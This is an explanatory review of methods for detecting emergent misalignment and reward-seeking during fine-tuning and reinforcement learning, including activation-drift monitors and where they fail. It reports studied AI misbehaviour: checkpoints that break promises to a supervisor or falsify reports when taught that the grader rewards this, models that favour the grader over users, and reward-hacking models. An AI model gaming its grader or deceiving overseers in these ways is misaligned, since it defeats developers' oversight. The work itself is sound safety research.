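The most direct way to measure a model's response is to change its prompt or training data and observe its behaviour. The changes are large enough to affect the model's answers, unlike the vanishingly small data shifts behind susceptibilities. Researchers measure the behaviour itself, so they don't need a theory linking the measurement to behaviour, but the results are harder to interpret. If a new prompt or extra training produces harmful answers, the tendency may already have been in the model, or the change may have introduced it.

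### Branching from a checkpoint

To test a change in the training data, a developer makes two copies of a checkpoint and trains both briefly, with the same number of steps, learning rate and order of examples. One copy gets altered data, for example with bad medical advice in 5% of the examples, while the other gets the same questions with only good answers. The developer then asks both copies the same test questions, divides the difference in behaviour by the size of the change, and discards the copies. Repeating this at later checkpoints shows whether the effect of the same change grows. Truong's weight-decay experiment used this design but compared losses on an arithmetic task.

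The branches should use the same learning rate at every checkpoint, even if the main run lowers its learning rate over time. Otherwise, ten steps of training on altered data will change the weights less at later checkpoints, which could hide an increase in the model's response.

These tests require many answers when the behaviour is rare. If the altered data raises the misalignment rate from 0.5% to 1.5%, the developer needs about 1,550 answers from each copy for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The copies also differ by chance, so the developer needs more than one pair per checkpoint.

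Changing a prompt is simpler than changing training data because it involves no training. The weights stay the same, so the model must already have been capable of any behaviour the new prompt brings out. But a model can also behave badly because the prompt tells it to, so the most informative changes are those that wouldn't affect a harmless model.

### Mixing bad advice into the training data

In an exploratory experiment, a researcher fine-tuned two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, on mixtures of good and bad medical advice from data released by Turner's team. Bad advice made up 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of the examples. The researcher compared each model's activations at one layer with those of a model trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, the activations moved 28% as far as they did with 100%, and with 10% they moved 45% as far. Graded answers to 400 open-ended questions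 showed little misalignment until all the examples were bad advice.

Better questions narrowed this gap. The researcher had an AI agent rewrite the questions over many rounds, keeping changes that revealed misalignment at lower doses, and the improved set detected it at doses as low as 50%. The most effective questions tended to offer a fixed choice, raise the stakes, or mention a precaution that seemed to make a risky option acceptable. The original questions had therefore missed misalignment that was present at 50%. No questions brought it out at 5% or 10%, so it could have been either hidden or absent at those doses.

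Like the sparse-autoencoder experiment on GPT-4o, this one compares separately trained models with different proportions of bad data, so it doesn't give a lead time. A model trained on 5% bad advice doesn't become the 50% model if training continues, and it might never give a misaligned answer, because it is trained on 19 good examples for every bad one. With batches of 16, a 5% run has processed 80 bad examples and 1,520 good ones after 100 steps, while a 100% run reaches 80 bad examples after five steps, with no good ones.

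The activation figures also fail the halving test for a small perturbation. The movement was 4.5 times the dose at 10% and 5.6 times the dose at 5%, so halving the dose raised this ratio by about a quarter. Even 5% may be too large a change for the response to be proportional, or the difference may be due to chance. A straight line through the two points gives a movement of 11% at a dose of zero, as would happen if any two models trained only on good advice differed by that much. Training a second good-advice model with a different random seed would help decide between these explanations.

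To use the same data for early warning, a developer could take successive checkpoints from one run and briefly train a copy of each on a mix that is 5% this data. If the copies' response to this training grew from checkpoint to checkpoint before the main run's answers changed, the test would have detected the change early.

### A default prompt that raised the misalignment rate

Even an ordinary prompt can bring out behaviour that a standard test misses, as happened by accident with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As a control for another experiment, a researcher fine-tuned the model on 10,000 conversations meant to make it more helpful and harmless. When a conversation has no system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's first message), Qwen's formatting software inserts a default one: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." The researcher therefore unintentionally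 included this text in all 10,000 training examples.

The researcher then tested the model with the full prompt and with the first sentence removed. These are the rates of misaligned answers, averaged over 26 questions:

| Model | With the identity sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned, first seed | 4.99% | 2.08% |
| Fine-tuned, second seed | 5.20% | 1.05% |
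| Fine-tuned, third seed | 5.36% | 1.68% |

The original model gave no misaligned answers in 650 attempts under either prompt, so the sentence doesn't cause misalignment by itself. Fine-tuning created the behaviour, and the sentence made it more frequent. It is unclear why supposedly good data had this effect. An audit of the dataset the conversations came from judged about 6% of its preferred answers not harmless, and the fine-tuning may also have weakened Qwen's safety training.

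Some of the gap comes from excluding incoherent answers. This removed about 17% of the first model's answers with the identity sentence and 3% without it. If all answers count, the rates are 3.5% with the sentence and 1.9% without it.

The identity sentence raised the average rate by only 0.04 percentage points on the eight questions from the original emergent misalignment work, so a test using only those questions would have missed the effect. It raised the rate by 4.19 points on 18 questions that asked for practical advice. One asked whether to borrow on a credit card to buy more of a stock that had fallen by 40%. With the identity sentence, the fine-tuned model sometimes answered yes if the stock made up most of the user's portfolio. The researcher wrote these 18 questions for the project, and three questions accounted for almost half of the total effect, so another set could give a much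 larger or smaller gap.

The researcher had set out to reproduce work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, who call this kind of behaviour conditional misalignment. In one of their experiments, the misalignment rate rose from 6% to 13% when the prompt included an instruction from training.

A developer could test every checkpoint with and without text that recurs in the training data, such as default prompts and formatting. The Qwen researcher tested only finished models, so we don't know whether misalignment appeared earlier in training with the identity sentence than without it.

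Prompt changes are less reliable in models that can recognise a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both success and failure. In the successful case, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. In the failed case, a model had to choose between what users wanted and what a grader wanted. It chose what users wanted, but wrote in its reasoning that it did so because graders would reward that choice.

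### Teaching a model opposite beliefs about its grader

Both examples involve reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it expects to be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Reward-hacking, by contrast, means getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could cheat on a coding task but doesn't, because it reasons that a grader would probably detect the cheating. This model is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking. Its outputs are what the designers wanted, so testing them will not distinguish it from a model with better motives until what the grader rewards differs from what the designers want.

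Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, created such a conflict by fine-tuning models on invented documents. One copy of a model trained on articles, memos and transcripts in which OpenAI's grader rewards one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

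grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of that style when the grader prefers the opposite

If a model writes explicit loops 70% of the time when it has learned that the grader likes them, and 40% of the time when it has learned the reverse, the gap is 30 percentage points. A positive gap means that the model's behaviour shifts towards what it has learned the grader likes.

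The opposing preference is necessary because an earlier version without it failed. The team had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents saying that EU law required a certain style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and it adopted the style. A model trained to please users could similarly infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

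The team tested the method on three models it had trained, one each to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because that training had not fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader. Two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests provided a more independent check. In one, the average grader gap for a coding style rose from 33 to 86 points after the training. In the other, it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned to seek reward less strongly.

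The team then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, which aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

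Later checkpoints might simply learn more from the documents. If so, the gaps between users, leadership and EU law should also grow, although a gap that starts near zero could stay there. The team examined this explanation and several others, such as longer reasoning, and found none that accounted for the results.

They also replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its work. This is how often it broke the promise:

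| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards completing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds, which the team uses for most comparisons because percentages can't change much near 0 and 100. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

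Both checkpoints often broke promises before the extra training, and the late one did so about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards completing the task. A standard test would have recorded the broken promises but not how much the late checkpoint's honesty depended on the grader. If the model had expected the grader to reward honesty, it might have passed the test for the wrong reason.

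This is the closest case so far to tracking a response through the training of a large model, but it doesn't show advance warning. The team didn't define when the unwanted behaviour began, and reward-seeking was already visible at the earliest checkpoint. In tests designed to elicit it, the earliest and latest checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts and acted on what the grader seemed to favour in 39 to 42%. These rates barely differ between the two checkpoints, while the grader gap grew severalfold, so the gap seems to contain information that the rates don't. However, Schoen and Nitishinskaya had found that explicit reasoning about graders increased over the same run, so someone reading the model's reasoning might have noticed the trend too.

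Højmark and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a sudden rise in the gap during training could warn developers that a grader is rewarding something they did not intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, recommends auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training. To track one coding style and one pair of parties, a developer would have to fine-tune two copies of every checkpoint, each on about 20 million tokens.

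The growth may also be specific to o3 or to this one run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests). The null result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the recipe doesn't suit it.

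### Why reward-seeking might spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It describes the training pressures on a trait quantitatively. The aim is to find which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause.

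A simpler calculation shows how such a pressure can work. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in a fraction p of its attempts, and those attempts earn Δ more reward on average. The most basic reinforcement learning algorithm raises the log-odds of this reasoning at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)Δ. If Δ is positive, the reasoning becomes more common, but slowly at first, because a model that rarely reasons this way is rarely rewarded for it. The time until the reasoning becomes common is roughly proportional to 1/(pΔ), where p is the starting fraction.

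More varied training favours traits that work on every kind of task. A trick that works on only one kind is reinforced only when that kind comes up. If training covers D equally common kinds of task, the trick therefore takes D times as long to spread. Reasoning about the grader can earn reward on all of them. If both traits have the same advantage, grader reasoning becomes common first when D is greater than the fraction of attempts that initially use the trick divided by the fraction that initially use grader reasoning. For a trick that starts in 1 in 100 attempts and grader reasoning that starts in 1 in 10,000, D must be greater than 100.

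*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be for it to dominate. The boundary beyond which it dominates is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. The simple calculation also gives a straight line. Neither the toy model nor the calculation shows that real training works this way, and o3's grader gap could have grown for other reasons.

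If traits do spread like this, critical slowing down would give no warning of them, just as it gives none for the patterns that deep linear networks learn. A branch test could still detect the growth. If a developer briefly gave extra reward for grader reasoning, the log-odds of that reasoning would rise about ten times as fast at p = 1% as at p = 0.1%. The test would not detect the growth any earlier than measuring p directly, but p is hard to measure when a model doesn't put its reasoning into words. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which an activation monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

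### Telling hidden behaviour from new behaviour

Extra training can create the trait it is meant to reveal. Any measurement made after fine-tuning is of a new model, while the developer wants to know about the original. In the promise experiment, the early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before after training on either set of documents. The team suspects that training on so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. The rates after fine-tuning are therefore a poor guide to how often the original model would break a promise, and the difference between the two copies is more informative. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not compare the original and fine-tuned models on a broad set of unrelated prompts, which could have revealed other side effects.

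Controls can separate the possibilities. The misalignment rates below are invented and come from branches of a single training run:

| Training step | No change | Brief training on good advice | Brief training on bad advice | Recurring training phrase added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| 300 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| 400 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 6% |

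At steps 100 and 200, brief training on bad advice produces the same small effect, so there is no sign that the model is changing. By step 300, the same training produces four times as much misalignment. The brief training could still be creating the behaviour in each branch, but the behaviour has become easier to create. For early warning, this may be as useful as finding hidden behaviour, because it suggests the main run is moving closer to misalignment. At step 400, adding a phrase to the prompt is enough to bring out misaligned answers. If the phrase has no effect on the model from before the run, as in the Qwen experiment, the main run has already created the behaviour and ordinary tests are missing it.

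The rise at step 300 could also be because the model now learns everything faster. A developer could check this by training further branches on something harmless but equally unfamiliar, such as an odd coding style. If the model also picks up that style four times as readily, the rise is not specific to misalignment.

If three training steps on bad advice bring out as much misalignment as thirty, the model probably had the tendency already, since a new one should keep growing with more training. This evidence is weaker than a prompt test, because a model can also learn something new quickly. Emergent misalignment took fewer than 40 steps in some of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs.

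## Comparison with monitors that read activations directly

Branching, sampling and contrastive fine-tuning take far more computing than running a checkpoint on some fixed prompts and recording its activations. Measuring responses is worth the extra computing only if it provides information that the activations don't, or provides it sooner. The most thoroughly tested activation monitor detects emergent misalignment accurately in small models, but usually no earlier than grading the models' answers does.

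### Turning a trait into a direction

A model's activations at one layer are a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find the direction in this space for a trait such as honesty, they run the model with system prompts that call for the trait and again with prompts that call for its opposite. They then subtract the second set's average activations from the first set's and scale the result to a length of 1.

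To measure how far a checkpoint has moved along that direction, they average its activations over fixed prompts and take the dot product with it. Suppose a model had only two activations and its honesty direction was (0.6, 0.8). If its average activations went from (1.0, 2.0) before fine-tuning to (0.5, 1.5) at a later checkpoint, the dot product would fall from 2.2 to 1.5. The drift along the honesty direction would be −0.7, a movement towards the activations that dishonest prompts produce.

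Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in July 2025, are directions of this kind for character traits such as evil and sycophancy. Software can extract one from a written description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

There is good evidence that some of these directions help cause misalignment. Nadaf extracted a small set of persona directions from a 14-billion-parameter model before any fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, although the model also no longer learned to give the harmful advice. Adding them to the original model raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4%. Random directions had no such effect in either experiment. But removing the persona directions from a model that was already misaligned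 eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so a monitor that reads only these directions might miss some of it.

### Seven traits and 468 checkpoints

Huy Nghiem and colleagues built and tested a monitor of this type in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They used seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts in favour and five against, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. They did this for four models with 7 to 9 billion weights: LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. During fine-tuning with LoRA, they measured drift along the seven trait directions every 10 steps, using the same 115 neutral prompts each time.

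The team trained a regressor to predict the misalignment rate in a checkpoint's graded answers from the seven numbers that measure drift at that checkpoint. It learned from 48 labelled runs on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture containing some harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics problems. An alarm goes off when the predicted rate exceeds the team's 6% danger threshold.

They then tested the monitor on 36 new runs with three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The best regressor, a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees), missed four dangerous checkpoints and flagged five safe ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a random dangerous checkpoint scores higher than a random safe one, was 0.989.

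The team gave other measurements to the same kinds of regressor:

| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Drift along an "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the adapter's weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Main axis of the seven-trait drift | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
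| Overall size of the activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. The honesty direction alone missed only 2.8%, so the choice of directions matters more than their number. But developers may have trouble telling in advance which directions will work. A set of three that had looked safest on the calibration runs (harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness) missed 29%, including every dangerous LLaMA checkpoint.

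The autoencoder comparison is less informative than it looks because Nghiem's team used small autoencoders. Each had 256 features and took a few seconds to train, whereas Wang and colleagues searched 2.1 million features in GPT-4o.

The main result probably also overstates how well the monitor works on new kinds of data. Two of the three test datasets consist of bad advice, like the medical data used for calibration, and the third never made any model misaligned. When the team left the medical data out of calibration and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous LLaMA checkpoints and all of the dangerous Qwen and Gemma ones. In a later analysis, they replaced all the bad advice in the calibration data with a dataset on reckless sports. The monitor then missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints on advice, compared with 68% without the sports data. The regressor seems to need examples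 of dangerous checkpoints from each model, but they can come from a different subject.

### Benign training also moves the activations

Fine-tuning on harmless data also changes a model's activations, so the team ran a control. They took prompts from the sports dataset, had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each, and fine-tuned the four models on either the reckless or the safe answers, with three random seeds each. The reckless runs ended with misalignment rates between 7.4% and 26.4%, depending on the model, and the safe ones with at most 0.5%.

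Across these 24 runs, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. Its predictions depended on more than how far the activations moved. In LLaMA, the safe answers moved the activations 72% as far as the reckless ones, but the predicted misalignment rate was only 21% as high. The monitor did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints, all with misalignment rates close to the 6% threshold.

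This is good evidence that the monitor can separate harmful from benign training. However, the reckless and safe answers came from different sources and might also have differed in length or style, which can distort results. For example, Rao and colleagues' misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good financial advice, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared once they made the good answers about as short as the bad ones.

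### The alarm usually comes at onset

Accurate detection did not give early warning. In the 24 main test runs that became dangerous, with four early alarms, 16 at onset and four late ones, the median lead time was zero steps and the mean only 0.4. The team's error counts for each model and dataset imply these lead times:

| Runs | Lead time |
|---|---|
| LLaMA on financial advice (three runs) | 10 steps in each |
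| Qwen on financial advice (three runs) | 20, 0 and −10 steps |
| Gemma on wrong professional advice (three runs) | −10 steps in each |
| All other dangerous runs (15) | 0 steps |

The early alarms look more like prediction errors than real advance warning. The alarm came one checkpoint early in all three LLaMA runs and one checkpoint late in all three Gemma runs, which would happen if the regressor's predictions were slightly too high for one combination of model and data and slightly too low for the other. Chance could also easily move an onset by a checkpoint, because a misalignment rate near 6% measured on 72 answers has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points.

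A median lead of zero is expected, because the team trained the regressor to predict the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint. A perfect regressor would cross 6% at the same checkpoint as the rate measured from graded answers. Early alarms also lower the accuracy scores. If the monitor had gone off exactly one checkpoint early in all 24 runs and made no other errors, those 24 alarms would have counted as false positives, giving a false positive rate of 9.6% instead of 2.0%.

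Lowering the alarm threshold would give earlier warnings but also cause false alarms. In the safe sports runs, the predicted rate ended at about 3.4% for LLaMA and 4.3% for Mistral, although neither model gave any misaligned answers at the end. An alarm set at 3% would have flagged all six of those runs. The regressor could instead be trained to predict the misalignment rate 20 or 30 steps later, which Nghiem's team did not try. There might be little to find before onset, because on average nine of the 13 checkpoints in each dangerous run were past the threshold, so onset usually came in the first third of training, after only three or four checkpoints.

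The monitor is still useful because it can replace most behavioural tests. At each checkpoint, it only requires running the model on 115 prompts, without generating or grading answers. The team recommends using it to decide when to run a full test.

### Earlier signs that activations change first

Earlier studies had made activations look more promising as a warning. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that their "toxic persona" autoencoder feature rose with amounts of bad data too small to produce misaligned answers. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on their main misalignment test but showed more deception on other tests. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (March 2026), Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao found that an activation monitor's score rose with the share of reward-hacking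 examples in the fine-tuning data. The rise was fairly steady in two model families and levelled off in a third.

Both results compare separately trained models. They show that activations can reveal a tendency too weak for a particular output test to detect, but not that activations change earlier in training than outputs do. Wang's team left open whether the method could identify problems before they appear in behaviour.

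Persona vectors can also be applied to the training data before a run begins. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on data with different amounts of false information. The more false the data, the further the models drifted along vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. Even before fine-tuning, the original model's activations showed these three traits more strongly when it read the falser data. Such a screen could warn developers before training, although data can be false without making a model broadly misaligned. If it works, developers would have less need for alarms during training, whether based on activations or responses.

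### Where the monitor fails

Nghiem and colleagues also tested how well the random forest worked outside the conditions they had calibrated it for:

| Condition | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4, a 14-billion-weight model not used for calibration | 0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, also not used for calibration | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, after retraining the regressor on that model | 16.4% | 0% |
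| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% |
| Starting from an already misaligned model | 100% | 0% |

A simpler linear regressor did better on the larger Qwen model, missing 34.5% without retraining, so the random forest had probably overfitted to the smaller models. Even rewording the prompts that define the traits raised the main test's miss rate to 8.8%. The rewording hardly changed the ranking of checkpoints (AUROC 0.984), so the main problem was that the 6% alarm threshold no longer suited the predictions.

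Full fine-tuning caused a similar problem. The AUROC stayed at 0.93, but the predicted rates were too low. The drift also reached its full size within 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA, so a monitor that reads activations every 10 steps would capture most of the change in its first reading.

Drift monitoring fails on misaligned starting models partly because drift measures distance from the starting model, and therefore begins at zero even if that model already misbehaves. Retraining the regressor on runs that start from misaligned models did not solve the problem. With danger thresholds of 5% to 15%, the retrained regressor flagged every safe checkpoint. With a threshold of 22%, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones.

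Longer training caused false alarms. In benign runs of 626 steps, a version that read only the main axis of drift flagged about 69% of checkpoints. The team fixed this by giving the monitor the step number as well and adding a long benign run to its calibration data. The monitor then caught every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on financial advice and flagged at most 2.8% of the benign checkpoints for any model.

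Even the sign of the drift can depend on the training method and the prompts. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code. With LoRA, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned and its activations moved towards a misaligned persona direction. With full fine-tuning, 0.3% were misaligned and the activations moved away from that direction. But on a second set of prompts, the activations moved away under both methods, and further with full fine-tuning. An alarm triggered by movement towards the persona would therefore have flagged the LoRA model on the first set of prompts but missed it on the second.

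Fixed directions are even harder to justify during pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model's persona vectors can be distinguished at the earliest checkpoints examined but keep changing before they stabilise. A change in a trait score could therefore mean either that the trait has changed or that the old direction no longer represents it.

### A fair test of whether responses add anything

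No published study appears to have compared how well a response measurement and an activation monitor warn of unwanted behaviour in the same training runs. The closest comparison is in *Concept Influence* (2026), which compares two ways of tracing a behaviour back to the training examples that caused it: methods based on persona vectors, and gradient-based influence, which is related to susceptibilities. The paper reports higher accuracy from a method that combines the two, which is some reason to think that they contain different information. But it doesn't address how early either would give a warning.

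In theory, measuring a model's response to small distribution shifts has an advantage in the flattening-well case, where a monitor that reads only the model's current state would detect nothing. If misalignment instead builds up steadily from the start of fine-tuning, the activations also change from the start, and measuring responses has no obvious advantage.

Two existing response measures could be tested first. One is Nadaf's first-step estimate, which takes little compute but isn't specific to harmful data. For steps of equal size, the first step on benign chat moved the margin towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did.

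The other comes from Costa and Vicente's *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026). They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different characters, and measured how much the average answers varied between characters. They call this susceptibility, though it involves large changes to the prompt, not a small shift in the data. It rose by an average of 70% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and was higher than after fine-tuning on secure code in all four model families. After fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, it rose by only 4 to 16%. They measured models only after fine-tuning was complete, so their results don't show whether the increase comes before the misaligned answers.

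The paired runs suited to studying susceptibilities during fine-tuning would also suit this comparison, provided the good and bad answers had similar length and style. Both monitors should use the same probe prompts and have access to the same information, so if the response measurement uses harmful text as its perturbation, the activation monitor should be able to use that text to build a direction.

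Researchers should also give both monitors the same number of labels. The calibration runs for the trait monitor required about 45,000 graded answers. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that a few positive examples can be enough when benign ones are plentiful, which would reduce the labelling work. But its evidence includes spam detection, a much easier task than recognising a new form of misalignment. Researchers should train both monitors to predict whether onset will occur within, say, the next 20 steps. Otherwise they would again reward an alarm that goes off at onset rather than before it.

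If both methods used the same amount of computing, the activation monitor would have an advantage over the response measurement because it could take readings much more often. In runs like the ones Nghiem's team used, with about 125 steps, the 100 or so draws for a single susceptibility estimate would take slightly more computing than reading activations after every step. Gradient-based estimates such as Nadaf's would be at a smaller disadvantage.

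Some other signals take less compute. One is the size of the gradient, which Arnold and Lörch used as an early signal. Rao and colleagues saw no clear spike in it, apart from one near step 200 that they considered spurious. Another is how closely the direction of the weight changes matches a known misalignment direction. Schreiber and Goldstein cite evidence from Fierro and Roger that this can detect misalignment during training, though so far only in models with about 7 billion weights.

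Researchers would then set every alarm so that it goes off in at most 5% of benign runs, and compare how many dangerous runs each one catches and how early. To be 95% confident that an alarm's true false-alarm rate is below 5%, they would need at least 59 new benign runs, even if none of them set it off. The trait monitor had no false alarms in 12 benign runs, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 22%. To compare lead times, they could count how often each of two alarms came first in the dangerous runs. With 24 independent runs and no ties, one alarm would have to come first in at least 18 for the difference to be statistically significant.

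The most useful comparison would be between three monitors: one that reads activations and the unperturbed margin, one that reads only the response to small distribution shifts, and one that reads all of these. The response measurement adds information if the third monitor warns earlier than the first at the same false-alarm rate, even if the second is worse than both.

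## Setting up the monitor and acting on an alarm

None of these methods is both light enough on compute to use at every checkpoint and reliable enough to justify ending a training run. A developer can combine them by using a low-compute signal to decide when to run the more demanding methods. Researchers have tested most of the parts separately, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

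### A procedure for one fine-tuning run

1. Before the main run, fine-tune the same starting model on the same prompts with good answers, using the same schedule and several random seeds. These are the benign controls.
2. Take the cheap reading throughout each control run and use the results to set the alarm level.
3. Start the main run and take the same reading at every checkpoint. Save each checkpoint together with the optimiser's state, so that training can resume from it.
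4. If a reading passes the alarm level, repeat it, check for harmless causes, and run a perturbation test such as branching.
5. Test behaviour heavily, whatever the perturbation test shows, and then decide what to do with the run.

The fifth step is necessary because nobody has measured how often perturbation tests miss a real problem. Their main use here is to show whether the model is becoming easier to push towards bad behaviour while its answers still look normal.

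A simple alarm level is the highest reading from any control run. With 20 controls, a new benign run has a 1 in 21 chance (just under 5%) of exceeding it at any checkpoint. Because the comparison uses each run's highest reading, you don't need to work out how strongly neighbouring checkpoints are correlated.

The alarm threshold has to be set separately for each model. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* describes an alarm for long runs that estimates the probability that a checkpoint is dangerous. With the threshold at 20%, the alarm flagged 90% of benign checkpoints on Qwen and none on LLaMA. At 60%, it flagged no benign checkpoints on either model but missed 26% of LLaMA's dangerous ones.

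Activation drift is the best-tested low-compute signal, although it usually gives no lead time. Another option is to compare the weight changes at each checkpoint with those from reference runs. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.995 for separating benign checkpoints from those trained on data with 5% harmful examples. For models with a planted backdoor, the AUROC was 0.232, worse than chance, and adding a backdoored reference run raised it to 0.721. The method therefore depends on having reference runs that include the right kind of problem. It also detects harmful training rather than predicting when misbehaviour will start.

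### What it costs

Suppose a run lasts 600 steps, with 16 examples per step and a checkpoint every 10 steps. The unit of compute here is one forward pass over one text. Assume training on a text takes three passes, and writing and grading an answer takes five, because models write one token at a time. Training then takes 28,800 passes.

For the low-compute signal, the developer reads activations on 115 prompts, as in the trait monitor. Assume this signal triggers an alarm at three checkpoints. Each time, the developer trains three pairs of 10-step branches and measures the margin between misaligned and aligned answers on 115 questions. The developer then grades 3,000 answers, which would give a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers.

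| Measurement | Passes each time | Times per run | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation reading | 115 | 60 | 6,900 |
| Branching test | 4,260 | 3 | 12,780 |
| Heavy behavioural test | 15,000 | 3 | 45,000 |
| **Whole staged procedure** | | | **64,680** |
| 720 graded answers at every checkpoint | 3,600 | 60 | 216,000 |
| 720 graded answers every 50 steps | 3,600 | 12 | 43,200 |
| Sampled susceptibility at every checkpoint | 32,800 | 60 | 1,968,000 |

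The last row assumes 100 draws, each with one training step, the same margin measurement and 50 harmful texts. A single susceptibility estimate would take more compute than the whole training run. All of these plans would also need a test of the finished model, which the table leaves out.

The staged procedure uses less than a third as many passes as testing behaviour at every checkpoint, but 50% more than testing every 50 steps. A run with no alarms needs only 6,900 passes, but 20 control runs with readings would take 714,000. The procedure would save that many passes after four runs without alarms compared with testing every checkpoint, or after 20 compared with testing every 50 steps. A developer who plans only one or two fine-tunes would do better to use the compute for behavioural tests.

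### Harmless causes of an alarm

Given how rare bad runs may be, most alarms could be false even with a low false-alarm rate. Some causes are easy to rule out:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The learning rate changed | Continue two copies from the checkpoint before the change, one at the old rate and one at the new |
| The data mixture changed | Switch a benign run to a harmless version of the new mixture and see whether its reading rises too |
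| The model learned a harmless skill | Compare with controls that learned the same skill, and see which probes moved |
| The sampler or software is faulty | Measure an old checkpoint again; it should give its old reading |

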